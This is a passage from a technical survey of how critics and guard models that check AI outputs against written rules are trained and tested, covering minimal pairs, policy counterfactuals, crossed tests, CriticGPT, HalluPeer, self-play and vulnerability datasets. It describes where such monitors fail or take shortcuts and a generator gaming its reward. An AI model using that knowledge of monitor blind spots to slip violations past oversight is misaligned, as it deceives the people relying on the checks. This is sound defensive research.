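The two cases on the left comply and need scores above 0, while the two on the right are violations and need scores below 0, which makes the two sums unequal. The critic can still get three of the four right, so 75% accuracy on individual cases doesn't show that it applies the rule to the reply. A stricter measure is the share of sets in which it judges all four cases correctly, which extends paired accuracy to four members. Random guessing gets 6.25% of sets right. A critic that ignores the rule gets none, because it gives each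 reply the same verdict under both limits.

Policy counterfactuals without minimal pairs have the opposite weakness. If every reply in the data granted the refund, the critic could predict a violation whenever the policy had the 30-day limit, without reading the reply. Sadhu and colleagues met this problem in their audit of compliance detectors. They first built 208 pairs, each showing the same case under a permissive rule and under a prohibitive one. Small classifiers trained on the internal activations of language models reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94 on these pairs. When the researchers combined each of two rules with each of two cases, the best classifier reached only 0.67. Much of the earlier success probably came from recognising which rules were permissive.

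A critic could also memorise four cases about one ticket, so training data for the refund rule would need many different limits and ticket ages.

### How little most benchmarks need the rule

Sadhu and colleagues also tested what happens when the rule is missing or wrong. Their main data was OmniCompliance, a collection of real enforcement cases in 20 regulatory and policy domains, from which they removed the field stating each case's outcome. Their detector, the Internal Compliance Score, takes a language model's activations at the end of a case and measures how far they lie along the direction from the average violating case to the average compliant one. They refitted the detector for each version of the input.

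| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case with its own rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 |

Deleting the rule caused no significant drop in any domain. The result held for two larger Llama models, but two Qwen models showed small drops in two domains each.

This result reflects the data at least as much as the detector. The researchers refitted the detector each time, so the test shows whether the rule was needed, not whether a detector could use it. A model that only counts words also did slightly better without the rule (its AUROC rose from 0.896 to 0.931). Reading the rule adds little when the wording of a description already suggests a violation.

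Word counts largely solve four of the seven benchmarks, including OmniCompliance. In two others of the four, DynaBench and AIReg-Bench, the telltale words are also in the text being judged. AIReg-Bench has labels from human experts, so careful labelling doesn't prevent the problem. In SafePyramid, the telltale words are in the rule instead. Word counts from the rule alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.90, while those from the conversation alone scored exactly 0.5.

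Yang and colleagues' CompliBench, the April 2026 dataset in which a simulated agent follows altered guidelines, is borderline at 0.879. The dataset records the guideline behind each turn, and in 823 of the 830 violating turns, the recorded guideline is the altered version. A word-count model given this field reached 0.990, so anyone training a critic on CompliBench has to exclude the field from the input. IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows its formatting instructions, had the lowest figure, 0.574.

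### The crossed test

To test whether detectors can use a rule when they need it, Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 templates in eight domains. Each template has two rules and two cases, for 800 combinations in total. In one template, a bank may run simplified checks on a dormant account if its balance is below a limit. The first rule sets the limit at $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones, and the second rule swaps the limits. The bank has run simplified checks on an account holding $2,500.

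| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violates | Complies |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Complies | Violates |

A detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. A program calculates the correct verdicts. Word-count models scored exactly 0.5 whether they saw the rule, the case or both. Someone read 45 of the templates and found only minor faults, such as a duplicated article.

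| Detector | AUROC | All four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Compliance Score, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best classifier trained on the crossed data | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Most of the fast detectors got fewer than 6.25% of the sets right, the rate expected from guessing. This suggests they gave the same verdict when the rule or the case changed. The result was inevitable for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which apply a fixed list of harms and never receive the rule.

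The last two rows come from the same model with the same information, so the information was sufficient. But Sadhu and colleagues ran the reasoning version on only 40 templates, with one prompt and one random seed. The reported percentage matches 29 of 39, so one template apparently went unscored. The 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 85%. Reasoning also used far more computation than a one-word verdict. They conclude that the test is solvable, but don't claim that written reasoning is necessary or sufficient.

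The test is also narrow. Every verdict depends on looking up a limit and comparing two numbers, which is hard for a small model to do in a single step. Many written rules don't require this, so a detector that fails here might still apply a rule such as "do not give discounts". Latent Policy Guard was also the main guard Sadhu and colleagues tested that accepts written policies, so their results don't show how others would do.

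### Citing a rule and applying it

Guards that accept written policies are meant to avoid the limits of a fixed list of harms. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) motivate their guard with a case close to the refund example, in which Air Canada had to honour a refund its chatbot had mistakenly offered. They assembled about 5,000 rules, including one that allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models wrote a conversation for each policy, and GPT-4o labelled it one rule at a time. The resulting dataset, DynaBench, has a separate test set of 543 examples with different rules.

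The guard is trained on many policies, but each conversation was written for its own policy. No conversation is repeated under a policy that reverses the verdict, so the guard may learn what violations generally look like.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) found signs that a guard model can reach its verdict without using the rules. They deleted only the broken rules from violating examples, which should change the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict correctly in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model not trained as a guard, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and Qwen3-4B detects far fewer violations to begin with. In the same paper, reordering the policy on another benchmark reduced DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

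Li and colleagues' own model, Latent Policy Guard (LPG), has to name the broken rule in its verdict, as in "unsafe, policy 3". Before giving the verdict, it reasons in ten internal vectors instead of written text, which makes it about eleven times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Li and colleagues expected that naming the rule would tie the verdict to the policy and encourage the model to really understand it. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled policies and deleted rules, LPG scored 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

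Sadhu and colleagues then tested LPG on 200 violating cases from their crossed set. Each policy contained the broken rule and four irrelevant rules from other domains. LPG flagged 182 of the cases, and the researchers changed the policy to see how many of those verdicts would become "safe".

| Change to the policy | Should become "safe" | Became "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the broken rule | 100% | 44.5% |
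| Replace it with its permissive counterpart | 100% | 7.1% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 0% | 2.7% |

After the replacement, all 182 cases complied, but LPG still flagged 169 of them. The replacement therefore changed only 7.1% of its verdicts, about the same share as merely reordering the policy did (7.5%). Yet LPG cited the position of the broken rule correctly 91 to 95% of the time.

These results are compatible because finding the relevant rule can be much easier than applying it. If a case concerns a dormant bank account and only one of five rules mentions dormant accounts, matching the topic is enough to find the rule. Similarly, a critic could cite the refund rule because the reply mentions refunds, and flag the reply because it grants one, without checking the rule's limit.

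LPG's verdicts depend on the policy, since removing the broken rule changed almost half of them. But LPG apparently responds much more to whether a relevant rule is present than to what the rule permits. The replacement is also a subtle edit, which in the bank example only swaps two limits. Changing a rule from "prohibited" to "allowed" might have had a larger effect.

LPG's results on the DynaBench test set are harder to interpret. Its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. LPG's input was limited to 1,024 tokens in this test, so a long policy could push out much of the conversation. The lower scores with a policy may reflect missing text more than a failure to use rules.

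Strong models can fail at the earlier step of finding the right rule. Yang and colleagues find that judges on CompliBench are limited mainly by mistakes about which guideline applies. Checking which rule a judge cites would catch that mistake but would miss LPG's.

### A fast guard that follows some edits

One fast guard has done better with changed rules. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter classifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. They edited five kinds of rules, covering recipients, publication, storage region, data retention and security authorisation. Each kind had six cases whose verdict should change and six controls whose verdict should stay the same. With a refund rule, for example, a 20-day-old ticket would be a control because it qualifies under both a 30-day and a 60-day limit.

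The classifier has two outputs trained on the same internal representation. One chooses between "compliant" and "violation", and the other between "safe" and "unsafe".

| Output | Right before and after the edit, 30 cases | Controls right, 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 | 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 | 24 |

The errors are most informative for data retention, where the edit shortened the limit from 90 days to 30. The first output kept the verdict "compliant" for all six cases that had become violations. The second output changed all six correctly, and its errors appeared only in the controls, where it called six cases of 14-day retention unsafe although 14 days was within the limit.

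The test is small, and Hu and colleagues constructed the cases themselves. Still, the results suggest that a model can respond to a changed rule in one pass, at least when the change is plain. Both outputs failed on some of the retention cases, which require a numerical comparison like the ones in the crossed test.

### Training on changed rules

A simple way to vary the rule is to match existing outputs with existing rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) pairs 733 recordings of web agents with 2,195 rules. Its benchmark has 59,997 labelled pairs, about 82 per recording on average. A critic trained on them can't judge by the recording alone, because the same recording breaks some rules and complies with others. But the rules for one recording are not edits of each other, and some of the compliant pairs use rules drawn at random from the same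 domain. In those pairs, a critic can often be right just by noticing that the rule concerns something the agent never did.

*AdaGuard* comes closer to the crossed design. Its dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and its policies contain from 1 to 100 rules. Feng and colleagues made three kinds of changes to records of agents' behaviour and the policies that govern them:

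- Policy counterfactuals change a permission, condition, threshold or exception and leave the record alone.
- Behavioural counterfactuals keep the policy and change a fact in the record, such as whether the agent had authorisation, whether it refused, or whether a tool call succeeded.
- Structural changes reorder the rules, rename their identifiers or add relevant rules that the agent didn't break. The verdict should then name the same rules under their new identifiers.

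Behavioural counterfactuals resemble minimal pairs, and structural changes resemble invariance pairs. After each change, the researchers reassessed the whole policy and record instead of assuming that the verdict had flipped, because loosening one rule doesn't make a record compliant if the record also breaks another. They don't report how many examples are of each kind, or whether they applied both kinds to the same record, as a full crossed design requires.

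They first trained AdaGuard to imitate written analyses and verdicts, then used reinforcement learning. An exactly correct list of broken rules earns a reward of 1. If the list has the wrong rules, the reward is:

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 · F_seq

F_set measures how much the predicted and correct sets overlap, and F_seq also accounts for order. Suppose an agent broke rules 2 and 5. Listing only rule 2 earns 0.33, listing rules 2, 5 and 7 earns 0.5, and reporting no violation earns −0.5. The reward therefore encourages the model to find every broken rule, and missing one lowers the reward more than adding a false one.

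Rewarding the correct list doesn't by itself make the model apply the rules, as LPG's citations show. But if the data includes policy counterfactuals, a model that ignores the edited rule must get at least one version of the record wrong.

The table shows the percentage accuracy at telling violations from compliance, then the percentage of examples with exactly the right list of rules. DynaGuard returned only a verdict in this comparison.

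| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5 / 77.1 | 76.8 / 70.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 / – | 80.1 / – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 / 52.7 | 83.1 / 82.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1 / 61.0 | 80.9 / 80.9 |

The exact-list score for AdaptiveSafety includes the 500 compliant examples, where the right answer is that no rule was broken. AdaGuard-8B's precision and recall imply that it got 484 of these right, so it must have listed the correct rules for 287 of the 500 violating examples, or 57%. The same calculation gives 47% for GPT-5.2.

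AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did better on the test that came with its own training data. DynaGuard learned from conversations, so the records of tool use in AdaptiveSafety may have been unfamiliar to it. AdaGuard beat the general-purpose models on AdaptiveSafety but not on DynaBench, which suggests that some of its lead came from learning how its own dataset assigns labels.

The word-count shortcut in DynaBench probably doesn't explain DynaGuard's advantage on that benchmark. Sadhu and colleagues found the shortcut by training and testing within the test set. A word-count model trained on the official training set did little better than chance on the test set, so a guard trained on the same training data is unlikely to have learned the shortcut.

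None of this isolates the effect of the policy counterfactuals, because Feng and colleagues trained no version without them. All their results also come from single runs. The 8-billion-parameter model already scored 88.4% on AdaptiveSafety before reinforcement learning, so most of its performance came from the starting model and the supervised data. That data also included behavioural counterfactuals, structural changes and ordinary records of agents. Feng and colleagues kept related variants together when they split the data, so they could have used the test set to measure how often AdaGuard judges a record correctly both before and after a rule changes, but they report only accuracy on individual examples.

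## From inserted violations to natural ones

People or models inserted most of the violations described so far. A deployed critic has to find natural violations, which a chatbot or agent produces in ordinary use. These may differ in kind or location from inserted ones, and they lack the traces that editing leaves. A high score on inserted violations is therefore weak evidence that a critic will work in practice.

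### CriticGPT's inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues created most of CriticGPT's training data by what they call tampering. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

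Critiques are easier to rank when the contractor already knows about one serious bug. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a description of an inserted bug than when they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated code. Critics trained on data without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4.

The natural bugs in the test came from code where a human rater had already pointed out a clear problem. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on natural bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find, which put the human reviewers at a disadvantage and may explain part of the gap.

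After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT had also been trained more. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained a similar amount, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims.

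CriticGPT still raised false alarms, both nitpicks and invented bugs, much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more false ones. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the rate of false alarms fell to between the human and CriticGPT levels, and the critiques stayed about as complete.

These natural bugs are an incomplete sample, because a person had already caught every one. Two further tests included mistakes that people could miss. In the first, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when contractors re-rated flawless answers without a critique. In the second, contractors had to tell a passing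 program from a failing one on hard competition problems, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

CriticGPT dates from 2024 and builds on GPT-4, so its scores are out of date. McAleese and colleagues suggested that models take over the job of inserting bugs, because their bugs might be closer to the ones a chatbot makes. Most later datasets of inserted violations use models to make the edits.

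### HalluPeer and the cost of false alarms

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to insert errors into human-written reviews of machine-learning papers. Each error is a claim that the paper contradicts or doesn't support, such as a wrong number or a complaint that a baseline is missing when the paper includes it. The model rewrites one sentence at a time, and a check discards rewrites that mean the same as the original. The check confirms that the claim has changed, but not that the new claim is wrong.

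They trained Qwen3-32B to detect errors that Qwen3-32B itself had inserted, then tested it on errors from two other models. The table gives F1 scores for judging whole reviews from two conferences.

| Model that inserted the test errors | NeurIPS 2024 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The detector evidently doesn't depend on habits peculiar to Qwen. But all three models followed the same list of error types and rewrote sentences by human authors. Swapping models wouldn't remove a habit that language models share, so the detector could still depend on one.

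Real reviews are a better test. Two experts compared 1,161 ordinary NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 errors. The table shows how three models did on the same reviews. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Errors found | False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 29.5% | 337 | 5% |
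| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 of 20 | 22.1% | 252 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 of 20 | 0.3% | 3 | 85% |

The trained detector found every error, yet 13 out of every 14 flags were wrong. The reason is that errors are rare. If π is the share of reviews with an error, t the share of errors that the detector finds, and f its false-positive rate, then:

share of flags that are right = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f)

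On a test set where half the reviews contain an error, 82% of the same detector's flags would be correct. At the real error rate of 1.7%, 7% are correct. For half its flags to be correct at that rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.8%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. An editor who wants to catch every error can read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. But if one reply in 1,000 broke a rule, a guard with these rates that blocked replies automatically would block about 221 good replies for every bad one.

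Twenty errors are also too few to establish perfect detection. The 95% confidence interval for the trained detector extends down to 83%, and it caught three more errors than Claude Opus 4.7. Lin and colleagues inspected 200 flags from a larger set of real reviews and found that 11 were genuine, a share similar to the one above. Some false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the papers they were reviewing.

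Training on inserted errors helped less on real reviews than on edited ones. On edited NeurIPS reviews, the reported accuracy and recall imply that training cut the false-positive rate from about 35% to 13%. On real reviews, the rate fell only from 29.5% to 22.1%. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues built the dataset from reviews that matched the meta-review, a summary of the case for and against a paper. The error-free reviews in the dataset may therefore be less varied than ordinary ones.

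### The right errors in the wrong places

An obvious remedy is to make inserted errors more like natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They studied the mistakes such models make and wrote a program to imitate them. In a fifth of the worked solutions used for training, the program replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models were trained to predict the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

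On multiplication, the program imitated natural errors closely. Wu and colleagues collected 100 natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each step. For 95 to 99% of the natural errors, at least one version matched exactly.

Even so, the trained models often failed to notice natural errors. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the injected errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of the injected errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the injected errors and only 40% of the natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the injected errors and 8% of the natural ones, though Wu and colleagues didn't measure how well the program covered natural Sudoku errors.

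The likely explanation is that inserted and natural errors tend to occur on different steps. The program placed its errors at random, so many fell on steps that the model could calculate correctly. The model can detect such an error by redoing the step and getting a different answer. Natural errors fall on steps that the model gets wrong, and redoing one of those tends to give the same wrong answer. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake in 25% of cases.

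The experiment concerns self-correction, in which a model has to catch a mistake partway through its own solution and then produce the right step. A separate critic only has to recognise the mistake, and it can be a different model with different weaknesses. The recognition rates are therefore more relevant to critics, but they also fell sharply in five of the six combinations of model and task.

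This is a warning for any company that builds its critic and chatbot from the same base model. Suppose the chatbot wrongly grants refunds mainly when it miscounts the days across two months. A critic from the same base model may miscount them too. Changing "does not qualify" to "qualifies" in randomly chosen replies would mostly produce violations with easy dates, and the critic could learn to catch all of these without getting better at the hard ones. It is unclear how far the result extends to larger models. Wu and colleagues also didn't count how often the models admitted to a mistake they hadn't made.

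### Training the generator against the critic

Violations can also come from a model that learns what the critic misses. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, start with one base model and turn it into two. The generator reads a question and a document and writes an answer that the document doesn't support. The detector judges that answer ten times. If a is the share of the ten judgments that catch the error, the generator earns:

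1 − a if a is above 0, and 0 otherwise

An error that the detector catches twice in ten attempts earns a reward of 0.8. One that it always or never catches earns nothing, so the reward favours errors that are hard but possible to detect.

The generator can exploit the reward by writing a correct answer, which the detector will rarely flag. To prevent this, the generator earns the reward only if its response omits the known correct answer or names something found in neither the question nor the document. It loses a point for refusals and empty answers. With all these safeguards, nine of ten sampled responses contained an error, compared with none of ten without the two reward conditions.

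Yang and colleagues tested the detector on natural errors using RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. One round of self-play raised the F1 score of a detector based on Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9 to 80.5. The score of a version that reasons before giving its verdict rose from 70.1 to 74.3 over three rounds. Most of that gain came from one of the three tasks, writing descriptions of structured data, where the score rose by 9.2 points, compared with 1.4 on question answering and 2.0 on summarisation.

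They average the scores for the three tasks, which avoids a shortcut that *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found in pooled scores. Errors are far more common in the structured-data task than in the other two, so a rule that flags every answer in that task and passes everything else had an AUROC of 0.71 for one model's answers, almost as high as a leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75. Training on natural errors didn't guarantee that detectors would work on other datasets either. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, the detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55 on another question-answering dataset.

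To test whether the generator needs to change, Yang and colleagues replaced it with the frozen base model and kept the amount of detector training the same. The scores below are averages over the 11 collections in LLM-AggreFact, another benchmark for unsupported claims.

| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

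The gap of almost 11 points after the second round comes mostly from the decline with the fixed generator. A developer who stopped that training after one round would have been only 1.1 points behind the best evolving version. Training on the fixed generator's errors helped at first, but continuing made the detector worse, perhaps because it was learning patterns specific to a single source.

Self-play doesn't test minimal pairs, because the generator writes whole answers and the base model writes the faithful ones separately. The same reward could apply to a generator that can change only one phrase, as long as something other than the critic confirms that the change breaks the rule.

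### Real bugs and their patches

Software projects already contain natural violations paired with their corrections. When a developer fixes a security flaw, the project's history keeps both versions of the function. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 5,480 such pairs for PrimeVul, their dataset in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text.

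Security fixes often also change harmless code, so earlier datasets labelled many safe functions as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues count a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or the public description of the flaw points to it. Manual checks found that 86 to 92% of these labels were right, compared with 25 to 60% in earlier automatically labelled datasets.

Five code models trained on PrimeVul's older functions and tested on its newest judged both versions correctly in only 1 to 3% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In 84 to 88% of pairs they called both versions safe, possibly because just 3% of the training functions were vulnerable. Giving those functions more weight in training didn't solve the problem, and contrastive training, which pushes the representations of different classes apart, helped only marginally. GPT-4 did no better than guessing even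 when it reasoned step by step.

Ordinary accuracy hides all this. The guard model that Hu and colleagues tested with edited rules scored 96.9% on single PrimeVul functions in October 2026, but calling every function in PrimeVul's original test set safe would score 97.3%. On the paired functions, the guard's accuracy was exactly 50%, the score a critic gets by always giving both versions the same verdict. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that a critic can also get a respectable F1 score of 0.67 on the paired test by flagging every function.

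Larger general-purpose models vary widely. In *TREAT* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged both versions correctly in 90.8% of the PrimeVul pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called both vulnerable in 72.4%. The best accuracy on single functions in the same study was only 69.5%. The models may have seen the two versions of each pair side by side, which would turn the task into a comparison and help explain GPT-4.1's paired score.

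Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026), in *PatchCon*, provide the most direct evidence on training with real pairs. They used 4,314 pairs from the Linux kernel and CodeBERT, a small model with 125 million parameters. Their method, PatchCon, adds a penalty to the usual classification loss whenever a vulnerable and a safe function have similar representations:

penalty = w · log(1 + exp((similarity − m) / τ))

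Here m is a margin below which the penalty becomes small, and τ controls how sharply the penalty rises. The weight w is 2 for a function and its own patch, and 1 for two unrelated functions. DELTA, in the table below, is an earlier method that also uses patches as contrasts but gives them no extra weight. In a reversed pair, the model flags the patched version and passes the vulnerable one.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Both right | Same verdict for both | Reversed |
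|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 51.7% | 4.9% | 93.8% | 1.4% |
| DELTA | 57.3% | 20.6% | 73.4% | 6.0% |
| PatchCon | 60.3% | 32.6% | 55.3% | 12.0% |

When Lu and colleagues left out the pairs that match a function with its own patch, PatchCon's paired accuracy fell to 7.2%. It fell to 14.4% without the pairs of unrelated functions, so pairs with small differences were not enough on their own. Most of the improvement over CodeBERT came without the penalty. Training on the pairs with only the classification loss raised paired accuracy from 4.9% to 9.0%, and also letting the model read long functions in several chunks raised it to 23.8%. Adding the penalty and a term that draws functions with the same label closer raised it to 27.1%, and doubling the weight on patches raised it to 32.6%.

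The last two columns qualify the improvement. CodeBERT gave the two versions different verdicts in 6% of pairs, and correctly identified the dangerous version in 78% of those. PatchCon gave different verdicts in 45% of pairs, and was correct in 73% of those. PatchCon was much more responsive to small edits, but no better at telling which version was dangerous. Some decline is to be expected, because the few pairs that CodeBERT gave different verdicts on were probably the easiest.

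Lu and colleagues also tested the models they had trained on 111 pairs from flaws disclosed more than a year after the newest flaw in the training data. PatchCon again had the highest paired accuracy, so what it learned was not limited to the flaws it had seen. But it gets only a third of familiar pairs right, so it is still far from a reliable critic.

### Violations that no small edit can isolate

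PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions but only 5,480 pairs, so more than a fifth of its vulnerable functions have no nearly identical patched version. Sometimes the developer deleted the function or rewrote too much of it. Ding and colleagues also found that earlier datasets include vulnerabilities that span several functions, such as race conditions, which depend on the order in which pieces of code run. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, and Lin and colleagues concede that localised edits may not reproduce natural errors involving more complex reasoning. Minimal pairs for violations of written rules have similar gaps.

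Suppose, for example, that an agent skips a required step by cancelling a booking without confirming the customer's identity. Repairing the record means adding the question, the customer's answer and perhaps a database lookup, and the answer could change everything that follows. Deleting the check from a compliant record is simpler, but a later line such as "Thanks for confirming your details" may reveal the deletion, a clue that natural violating records lack.

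A reply can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. The customer with the 40-day-old ticket asks for a refund, and the chatbot answers, "Many of our tickets are refundable. Refunds usually arrive within five days. I've noted your request." The customer will expect the money, but no phrase is wrong by itself, so swapping one phrase can't correct the reply. Adding "Your ticket does not qualify" would, but a critic trained on such repairs could learn to look for a disclaimer instead of judging what the customer will believe. It might then pass a reply that puts the disclaimer after three paragraphs of encouragement.

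Other violations build up over a conversation. If a rule allows at most three offers of travel insurance and the agent makes four, deleting any one of them restores compliance. This gives a minimal pair, but the edit marks an arbitrary offer as the violation. If the rule instead forbids pressuring the customer, there may be no threshold. Each reminder is acceptable alone, and removing one leaves a slightly less pushy conversation that still breaks the rule. Whoever builds the pair would have to rewrite many turns, which would also change their length, their tone and the customer's reactions.

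Policy counterfactuals avoid some of these problems because they change the policy and keep the record the same. The conversation with four insurance offers breaks a limit of three but complies with a limit of five. The cancelled booking breaks a rule that requires an identity check but complies with one that doesn't. Both halves of each pair use the same unedited output, so a critic can't infer the verdict from the record alone, and the record can be one that an agent produced naturally. This works less well for the misleading refund reply, since few sellers would have a rule that permits it. For violations like that, a builder has to use whole replies with individual labels, which allow a critic to learn shortcuts.
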